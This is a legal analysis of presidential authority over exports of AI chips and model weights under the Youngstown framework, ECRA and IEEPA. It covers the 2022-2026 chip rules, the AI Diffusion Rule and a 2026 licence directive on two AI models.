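# Presidential power over exports of AI chips and model weights under the Youngstown framework

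## Jackson's three categories and the export control statutes

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2025 it extended the controls to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working AI model when combined with the model's architecture. In June 2026 the executive branch extended the controls again, to access to two AI models. During this period it also withdrew one major rule and allowed some chip exports, in certain cases in return for a share of the proceeds.

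The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, so whether each of these steps is lawful depends largely on what Congress has authorized. Courts approach such questions with a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a Supreme Court case about steel mills.

### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and their union failed to agree on new contracts, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the strike, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer.

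The Court ruled six to three against the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government did not rely on a statute. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and described the procedure in one as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black did not find the power in the Constitution either, because he considered taking over an industry to settle a labour dispute a job for lawmakers.

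Black also gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 to reject an amendment to the Taft-Hartley bill on labour disputes that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. Congress chose mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions instead.

Black's reasoning left little room for gradations of presidential power, which several of the justices who voted with him wanted. Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than Black had suggested. Tom Clark concurred in *Youngstown* without joining the opinion. He accepted that a President has extensive power in a grave emergency, so long as Congress has not laid down a procedure for that kind of emergency. Robert Jackson's concurrence could accommodate these views because it made the President's power vary with what Congress had done. Later courts took up his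 opinion. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Rehnquist called Jackson's three categories "analytically useful", and the majority in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) treated them as its regular framework for claims of presidential power.

### The three zones

Jackson, in *Youngstown*, sorted presidential actions by their relation to the will of Congress.

Zone one covers action under "an express or implied authorization of Congress". The President then has all the power the Constitution gives him, plus any of Congress's own powers that it can delegate to the executive branch by statute. Courts strongly presume that such an action is valid, and the challenger carries the burden of persuasion. If a court still strikes the action down, the reason is usually that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.

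In Jackson's second category, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on his independent powers, but Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which the President and Congress may share authority, or in which its division is uncertain. Congressional inaction may in practice invite the President to act. Jackson offered no rule for deciding these cases and expected them to depend more on events than on theory.

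Jackson's third category covers presidential measures "incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress". For these, the President can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold such a measure only by holding that Congress may not act on the subject.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category. He ruled out the first because the government conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure, and the second because Congress had not left seizure "an open field." It had legislated three procedures for getting supplies or protecting the economy, and Truman had used none of them. No statute expressly forbade seizing steel mills. Jackson inferred the prohibition from the procedures Congress had chosen, and Black's opinion also cited Congress's rejection of an amendment that would have authorized such seizures.

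Choosing the category therefore requires reading the statutes and their history, and a label such as "national security" does not settle it. Clark's concurrence drew on a foreign trade case, *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports. On the President's instructions, the navy seized the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing *from* one, and the Court held that the instructions could not make the seizure lawful. A clearly limited grant of power can thus amount to a prohibition on exceeding its limits. Whether it does is often debatable, as is the meaning of Congress's refusal to grant a power. A recorded vote against a power, as in 1947, is fairly good evidence of what Congress wanted, but a bill's death in committee is much weaker evidence because bills die for many reasons.

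### How much power the President has over exports alone

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and the President's authority over commercial exports comes mainly from delegation. *Youngstown* concerned a domestic industry, and Jackson was ready to give the President wide latitude in commanding the armed forces against the outside world. One could argue that an export ban deserves similar latitude because it is also directed abroad, but an AI chip on its way to a foreign buyer is private merchandise.

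The usual precedent for a larger presidential power is a case about an arms export ban. In May 1934 Congress made it a crime to sell arms to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were then fighting in the Chaco, if the President found that a ban might help restore peace. Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed the ban the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation and others with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The defendants argued that Congress had given the President its lawmaking power without a standard to guide him.

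Sutherland (1936), writing for the Court in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, rejected that defence. He reasoned that Congress may leave the President more discretion abroad than at home, because the President conducts the negotiations and has the confidential information. Congress had done so since 1794, when it let George Washington impose and lift embargoes on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it. Sutherland went further and described the President as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, with a power that does not require an act of Congress.

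Government lawyers relied on *Curtiss-Wright* in 1952 and again in 2015, with limited success. In a footnote to his *Youngstown* concurrence, Jackson pointed out that Roosevelt had acted under an act of Congress. That makes *Curtiss-Wright* a zone one case and much of Sutherland's opinion dictum (remarks unnecessary to the decision). Jackson thought Sutherland had at most hinted that a President might act abroad without Congress, and had not suggested that a President might act against it.

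The majority in *Zivotofsky* took the same view, even though the President won that case in Jackson's third category. Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it, and the executive branch refused. The Court held that the President alone has the power to recognize foreign governments. It declined to endorse any wider power over foreign affairs, and it listed easing trade restrictions among the decisions that may follow recognition but need legislative action.

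What remains of *Curtiss-Wright* still supports broad delegations in foreign affairs and gives courts a reason to read them generously. The major questions doctrine weighs against such readings because it requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political weight. Neither principle gives the President power to license commercial exports without a statute.

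### One set of orders, partly inside a statute

*Dames & Moore* arose from the Iran hostage crisis. In November 1979, after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and froze Iranian government property within US jurisdiction. The company Dames & Moore sued Iran's atomic energy organization and others for about $3.4 million for site studies for a planned nuclear plant, and obtained court orders attaching Iranian assets as security. In January 1981, Iran released the hostages under an agreement that required the United States to cancel such attachments and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the attachments and ordered the assets transferred, and the next month President Ronald Reagan suspended the claims.

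Rehnquist, writing for the Court, considered these measures separately. IEEPA's list of powers includes the words "nullify", "compel" and "transfer", and he refused to ignore them. Cancelling the attachments and moving the assets therefore fell in Jackson's first category, with the full presumption of validity. Suspending the claims fell outside that category because IEEPA did not authorize it, since a claim exists apart from any attachment that secures it, and Rehnquist also declined to find specific authority in the Hostage Act of 1868.

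The Court upheld the suspension anyway. Congress had legislated on closely related subjects and given the President broad discretion in that area. It had long known that Presidents settled citizens' claims by executive agreement. They had done so at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had created a commission in 1949 to distribute the proceeds. It had also passed nothing against the Iranian agreement. Rehnquist stressed that the holding was narrow. He added that executive actions lie along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition, rather than fitting neatly into Jackson's three categories.

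AI export controls need to be broken down in the same way. A licence requirement and a payment attached to the licence are separate measures, and Congress may have authorized one without the other. A measure that the statute's text does not cover may still be upheld if Congress has legislated on related subjects and has accepted a settled practice without objection. This is easier to show for chips than for newer controls, because the government has licensed exports of computing hardware for decades but had no practice of controlling model weights before January 2025.

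### What the two statutes grant

The main statute today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its operative sections, 4811 to 4813, are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. IEEPA's operative sections are in the same title, in the chapter *International Emergency Economic Powers*.

| | ECRA (sections 4811 to 4813) | IEEPA (sections 1701 and 1702) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the power | The President, who "shall control"; the Secretary of Commerce acts "on behalf of the President" | The President, who "may" act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise" |
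| Over what | "Export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction; also activities of US persons relating to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services | Exports, imports, transfers, use of and other dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest"; also foreign exchange, certain bank transfers, and trade in currency or securities |
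| For which purposes | Ten paragraphs of policy, including limits on other countries' military potential, support for US foreign policy, and US leadership in technology | To deal with the declared threat, and not for "any other purpose" |
| After which findings | No emergency; "full consideration" of the effect on the US economy | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or substantially abroad, and a declared national emergency over that threat |

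In ECRA, "items" means goods, software and technology. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Congress told the President to control these movements whatever the underlying transaction, including sales, gifts and shipments between branches of one company.

Section 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code authorises the Secretary to keep the list of controlled items, to require, condition and revoke licences, and to create exceptions. The Secretary may also tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence. This power is the basis for the is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. A final clause allows any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it.

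The statement of policy sets the limits. The government is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would contribute significantly to a threatening military potential, or to further foreign policy significantly. Under section 4811(11), it may use the authority only to further "all of the objectives" in the ten preceding paragraphs. Read literally, this would invalidate almost any control, since a single rule can hardly strengthen the defence industry, protect human rights and improve cooperation within NATO. A more workable reading is that the executive must weigh the whole list and may not pursue an aim outside it. Even that reading would bar the executive from using export controls to raise revenue, which is not on the list.

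Export control rules written by BIS count as presidential action under Jackson's test. Congress gave the power to the President and had the Secretary of Commerce exercise it on his behalf, which BIS does through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Truman also acted through his Secretary of Commerce in Youngstown. BIS has no constitutional powers of its own, so if ECRA does not cover a rule, the government must find another statute or rely on whatever power the President holds alone.

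### Export controls under emergency powers

For many years, Presidents used IEEPA to keep export controls in force when the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor, lapsed. The act was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it expire. The longest gap ran from August 2001 to August 2018. George W. Bush declared an emergency in Executive Order 13222, finding that the act's expiration left foreigners with unrestricted access to American goods and technology and that this access was itself an unusual and extraordinary threat. BIS continued to apply the EAR under that order, and Presidents renewed the emergency each year.

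After the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, presidents kept export controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This was awkward because IEEPA is for extraordinary threats from abroad, and the declared emergency arose partly from Congress's failure to renew a law. Yet Congress knew of the practice and left it alone for seventeen years. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then repealed most of the old act, kept the existing regulations in force and set no expiry date, so ordinary chip controls no longer require a declared emergency.

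ECRA mainly covers items and a short list of activities, whereas IEEPA extends to payments, investments and other dealings in property with a foreign interest. Joe Biden used IEEPA in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, a step that ECRA's provisions on items would not obviously have covered. IEEPA can also serve as a second source of authority if a court reads ECRA narrowly.

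IEEPA also imposes duties on the President. Under the U.S. Code, he must consult Congress "in every possible instance", report immediately each time he uses the powers, and report again at least every six months. He must also make a new declaration for each new threat. IEEPA's broad verbs have limits too. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The President also cannot use ECRA to avoid IEEPA's exceptions, including the one for informational materials, because section 4813(b) applies them to ECRA as well, with a narrow qualification for donations.

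The executive actions at issue are these:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip thresholds and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip controls and the first controls on model weights.
- April 2025: BIS tells Nvidia by letter that it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China.
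- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China if the government receives 25%.
- January 2026: BIS opens chips of the H200 class to case-by-case licensing for China.
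- June 2026: the executive branch extends export controls to access to two AI models.

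## Whether Congress authorized the 2022 and 2023 chip controls

The argument for placing the chip controls in zone one has four premises:

1. Congress may restrict exports.
2. Through ECRA, Congress delegated to the President the control of exports of items with both civilian and military uses, on grounds that include national security.
3. Advanced AI chips and the machines that make them are such items.
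4. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 stay within ECRA's terms.

Congress's power over exports is not in dispute, and ECRA's text clearly delegates it. Whether AI chips qualify as dual-use items depends on what they can do. The U.S. Code defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, law-enforcement or mass-destruction applications. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the two rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing for military planning and logistics, for autonomous systems that jam radar and other signals, and for calculations in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited a 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers with American processors, probably for work on nuclear explosives. The same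 chips run commercial data centres, so they also have the civilian applications the definition requires.

BIS named ECRA as its authority for the 2022 rule. The list of authorities for one part of the regulations it amended also includes IEEPA and several emergency orders, so the government had a second statute it could rely on. The 2023 rule amended the same regulations and also relied on ECRA.

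It is more debatable whether the rules stay within ECRA's terms. The act calls for "full consideration" of the effect on the American economy and for controls no wider than necessary. BIS tailored the 2022 rule in some respects. It set a presumption of denial for most licence applications, but promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies continue assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere. Still, the preamble has far more about Chinese weapons than about lost American sales, and a challenger could argue that BIS neglected the economic effects. ECRA's statement of policy does not require a published economic analysis, however, which weakens that argument.

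BIS also declined to control chipmaking equipment through the process Congress set out in section 4817 of Title 50 for emerging and foundational technologies, which includes a period for public comment. It cited the "urgent need" to counter China. Truman's lawyers gave a similar reason in 1952 for bypassing one of the seizure statutes, but Truman had no general power of seizure to use instead. BIS could rely on the general power in section 4813, which separately lets the Secretary of Commerce decide what goes on the control list. ECRA does not make the slower section 4817 process the only route for new technology.

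### The A100, the A800 and an American buyer

The 2022 rule added entry 3A090 to the control list. A chip needed a licence for China under this entry only if it met two technical tests. Its processing score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a speed that matters when thousands of chips train one model together.

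Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests in 3A090. Nvidia then designed the A800 for the Chinese market. It had the same score, but Nvidia slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second, so 3A090 did not cover it.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. This change brought the A800 under the rule. BIS also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. The A800 met this test too, with an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of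 about 6.04. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

Nvidia had broken no rule by selling the A800, but BIS could stop the sales without a new statute. ECRA leaves the thresholds for chips to the Secretary of Commerce, who may change them when a company designs a product to fall just below them.

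Suppose BIS had instead forbidden Nvidia to sell the A100 to a university in Texas. Under the U.S. Code, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the country, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Reexports and in-country transfers take place abroad. The sale of a finished chip to an American university is none of these, however dangerous the government thinks the chip is. IEEPA would not authorize the ban either, unless a foreign country or national had an interest in the chip. The ban would fall outside zone one and, like Truman's seizure, would be a command to a domestic industry without statutory authority.

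### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the A100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai is not exported from the United States, so BIS needs some other basis for requiring a licence.

The 2022 controls use the foreign direct product rules, which apply the Export Administration Regulations to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one version of the rule for advanced chips bound for China and another for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also extended a third version to 28 organizations on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose suppliers need licences. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made in factories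 abroad, where ordinary controls would miss them.

Section 4812 of the U.S. Code covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the exporter is American or foreign. Courts normally presume that American statutes apply only at home, but the statute's references to foreign persons, reexports and in-country transfers are enough to overcome that presumption. They do not settle how close an item's connection to the United States must be, and the jurisdictional phrase would limit nothing if BIS could decide that however it liked. Past practice helps the government, because the executive had used a foreign direct product rule for decades before Congress passed ECRA in 2018 and kept the existing regulations in force. A court would therefore probably accept that the phrase includes a chip made directly with American technology, especially if an American company designed it.

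A provision on Chinese chip designs has a much weaker connection to the United States. A company based in China that develops an advanced chip with certain American software may need a BIS licence to send the design out of China, for instance to a foundry in Taiwan. ECRA's text can be read to cover this case because the design is a product of American software, but the government would have more trouble showing that Congress had it in mind.

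### Americans who support Chinese chipmaking

The foreign direct product rules don't reach some chipmaking tools, so BIS tried to restrict those tools by regulating US persons. Since October 12, 2022, US persons have needed a licence to ship such tools to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, arrange the shipments, or service the tools there, even if the tools have no relevant American content.

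ECRA grants narrower power over people than over items. That power covers only activities "relating to specific" weapons and a few other subjects listed in the U.S. Code, and the list does not mention chip production. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to nuclear weapons and missiles, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard for an American engineer to know where the chips would go. It therefore required a licence even when the engineer could not determine the end use.

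Much depends on the word "specific". If it means identified weapons or programmes, a general ban on helping advanced chip plants is too broad, since many of these plants supply phones and servers. If it only introduces the categories that follow, the activity needs only to be "relating to" one of them, which is a loose connection. The second reading is plausible, and requiring a licence is a reasonable response to uncertain end uses. But Congress did not write a link between chips and weapons into the statute, so BIS had to infer one.

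Congress widened the list in December 2022, about two months after the rule. The list had covered foreign "military intelligence services", and the U.S. Code now refers to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The change helps the government where a plant supplies the Chinese army or police, but does little where the customers are commercial. Congress did not change the rule when it amended the list, which is at most weak evidence that it approved. IEEPA offers firmer support. The authorities that BIS listed include a 1994 order declaring an emergency over the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and IEEPA covers dealings in foreign-owned property, such as a machine in a Chinese plant. Even so, the restrictions on US persons have the weakest basis in ECRA of any part of the 2022 rule.

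### What a court can review

Very few court decisions interpret ECRA, partly because section 4821 of the act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS relied on this exemption to issue the 2022 rule without first inviting comments. The exemption also bars the usual lawsuit claiming that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored important evidence, so a company could not use such a suit to argue that 4,800 was a badly chosen threshold.

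A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress gave it, but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused a preliminary injunction to a Xinjiang textile company that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The court required it to show that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers in violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition. It was unlikely to do so because ECRA lists the protection of human rights among its foreign policy aims.

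The decision supports a broad reading of ECRA, but it came early in the case and under a standard that allows debatable readings that are not obvious violations. The court therefore did not decide that the government's interpretation is the best one. Section 4821 also does not grant BIS any power over exports. If ECRA did not cover a rule, an exporter could still sue, as the steel companies did in 1952.

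Companies also have commercial reasons not to bring such suits. David Del Terzo, a law student, observes in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) that importers could easily challenge tariffs because they paid them directly. Companies subject to export controls would rather avoid scrutiny from the agency that decides on their licences. The lack of a successful challenge to the chip rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are lawful.

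### Learning Resources and the objection from breadth

A challenger might concede that ECRA's words cover chip exports and still object to the scale of the controls. Gibson Dunn's client alert *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) called the October changes "an effective embargo" on the technology and equipment for making certain advanced chips. Del Terzo describes the controls as unprecedented in scope, with effects on hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. Under the major questions doctrine, general language may not be enough to authorize controls of that scale.

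The leading case is now *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs. President Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation to impose duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that none of the nine verbs in IEEPA's list conveys a power to raise revenue. The same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the President's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

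The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. They stressed that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years and that the government itself had valued the resulting trade deals at up to $15 trillion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result.

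Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources*, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He argued that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. The doctrine is partly a guess about what Congress means, and in his view Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion abroad. He relied on a footnote in Robert Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence, which accepted that strict limits on delegation at home do not apply in external affairs. He also cited *Dames & Moore*, where the Court upheld the suspension of claims without clear statutory authority. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not recognize it at all.

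That count offers the government limited reassurance, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs without the major questions doctrine and could read another statute just as strictly. Roberts left some room for deference. He rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs because the power to impose them in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, but he did not decide whether an exception applies to other powers. Gorsuch proposed in his concurrence that the doctrine may have less force where the President has some constitutional authority of his own over the subject.

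Gorsuch's test gives no simple answer for chips. Del Terzo points out that the President has no independent power to stop a private company from selling civilian goods abroad, which makes chip controls look like tariffs. But the same chips can help design weapons, and the President commands the armed forces. That military connection is faint when the buyer is a Chinese online shop rather than a Chinese weapons laboratory. The argument is also too broad if it makes every useful technology a military matter. The government would be safer relying on the statute.

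### Foreign targets and domestic industry

A student Note in the Harvard Law Review, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), draws a different line, between measures that use American economic strength to influence foreign actors and measures that use security as a reason to rebuild the domestic economy. The first kind is older and includes Carter's freeze of Iranian assets and the embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. The newer kind includes the 2018 steel tariffs, the blocking of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, and the 2025 tariffs. The Note would apply the major questions doctrine to the newer measures. Courts defer in foreign affairs because the executive has expertise and can act quickly and in secret, but these advantages matter little in a long programme to revive American factories. Congress has also usually kept control over the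 protection of domestic industry or delegated it narrowly.

Kavanaugh answered in *Learning Resources* that most foreign policy measures have large domestic effects, and that Congress can write a narrow statute when it wants one. He has a point about effects, since an embargo also hurts American sellers and courts would struggle to sort measures by the size of their domestic effects. The Note's distinction works better when it depends on how a measure is supposed to achieve its purpose. A protective tariff does so by changing what Americans buy and make, while a chip control does so by denying a product to a foreign user, and Nvidia's lost revenue is a cost of the policy.

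On that basis, the 2022 and 2023 controls belong with the traditional measures. They do not fit perfectly, because most of the older embargoes responded to particular crises, while rivalry with China over computing has no obvious end. But Congress wrote ECRA as a permanent system for the long-term task of limiting other countries' military potential.

The chip licences should survive even if a court applies the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources* the government had to find a power to tax in the word "regulate". Here the statute tells the President to "control" the "export" of items, and BIS requires licences to export them. The government has required such licences for computing hardware for decades, so only the amount of trade affected is new. A court that demanded clear authorization would be more likely to reject the restrictions on American engineers, because BIS must infer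 its authority over work at chip factories from a list of weapons. The licence requirement for designs that Chinese companies send out of China would also be more vulnerable than the chip licences.

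## Whether the statutes reach model weights and access to AI models

What counts as an export is less clear for model weights than for chips, which a company physically ships abroad. Weights are a file that a company can copy in seconds, and most customers never receive the file. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer from a computer that may be in another country. BIS did not restrict this remote use when it first controlled weights in January 2025, but the Commerce Department tried to control it in June 2026.

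### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Companies from eighteen places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. For China and other countries under American arms embargoes, BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country received an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million points, measured as the total processing score of the chips licensed to it. That is about 158,000 A100s at 4,992 points each. BIS would presume approval up to the allocation and refuse licences beyond it. A government that gave security assurances could have its allocation doubled, and data centre operators that passed a security review could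 obtain more chips outside it.

This part of the rule fits ECRA's text about as well as the earlier chip controls do, since it requires licences to export items. A challenger would have to argue that it was wider than necessary, because it capped sales to Poland, a NATO member, as well as to countries much closer to China. BIS answered that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. A court would probably leave that judgment to the executive.

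BIS introduced a new control, entry 4E091 of the control list, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, because nobody would need to steal them. Companies from the eighteen favoured places could receive weights without a licence in most countries if they met security conditions. BIS presumed it would deny licences for other companies, reasoning that a thief who obtained the weights once could copy them anywhere.

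BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. A French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. ECRA requires a link to the United States, and the link in this case is weak. The chips use American technology, but the French company's data and engineering also shaped the weights.

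BIS cited ECRA as its authority for the whole rule, in particular the general powers in sections 4812 and 4813. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, so no court ruled on whether ECRA covers weights.

### Whether weights are technology

ECRA defines technology to include information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Weights are information, so they qualify if they are necessary for one of those purposes. BIS described an AI model as a software program whose outputs are meaningless until training has set its weights. On that account, the program is the item and the weights are necessary to use it.

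One could object that this is circular. A blueprint or a manual is information about a machine, whereas weights are a large part of the model itself, and a court might more naturally call them software. ECRA covers exports of software too, so a shipment abroad is covered either way. The objection matters for foreign employees inside the United States, where the act reaches only the release of technology or source code.

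Congress defined technology broadly and expected the executive to add new kinds to the control list. There is therefore a good argument that a licence requirement for sending American-made weights abroad falls in zone one, even though the government has no long practice of controlling weights and BIS has never enforced such a requirement through the list.

### The directive of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

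In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) set out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared the exposed capability to a working cyber weapon and described the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

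Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow weakness, which exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of these vulnerabilities before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate but said it was grateful to the administration for working towards a quick resolution.

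On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, eighteen days after the first letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

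Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had already used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, often before it published broader restrictions. The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 covered sales of that chip to a whole country. The Anthropic letter covered nearly everyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident.

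### The two provisions Commerce cited

Commerce relied on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies, and on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations.

Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Secretary impose interim controls on technologies essential to national security, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Commerce could act by letter. But the power applies to technology identified through the section's interagency process, which allows for public comment. If Commerce skipped that process for Fable and Mythos, it used the power without meeting its conditions. Commerce could instead rely on the general power in section 4813, as BIS did for chipmaking equipment in 2022.

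Section 744.22 allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. The word "diversion" also helps the government, because an item sent to Canada can later reach a Chinese agency, and an online account is easy to share. But the provision refers to specific exports, while the letter covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

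Both provisions let Commerce require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but even read broadly, they do not make the use of a model an export. Whether anything has been exported depends on what leaves the company's servers and who receives it.

### Weights sent to a foreign data centre

A developer that copies its weights to servers in Singapore to give customers there faster answers has exported an item from the United States. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law because they are "the actual technology item itself". The developer would need a licence, which BIS could refuse or grant on condition that the developer block certain users from accessing the Singapore copy. Such a condition would let BIS regulate some remote use indirectly.

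This would not have achieved what Commerce wanted in June, because a developer that keeps its weights on American servers can serve users worldwide without exporting the weights.

### A foreign employee in the United States

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a company gives a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled weights, it has legally exported them to Canada. In 2025 BIS evidently thought that giving someone access to weights could be a deemed export, since it saw a need to exempt permanent employees of companies from the United States and the other favoured places from the licence requirement.

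The government has a good case for applying the rule to engineers who work directly with the weights, if weights count as technology. If a court classed them as software instead, the rule might not apply, because it excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code more than source code because people cannot read them as instructions.

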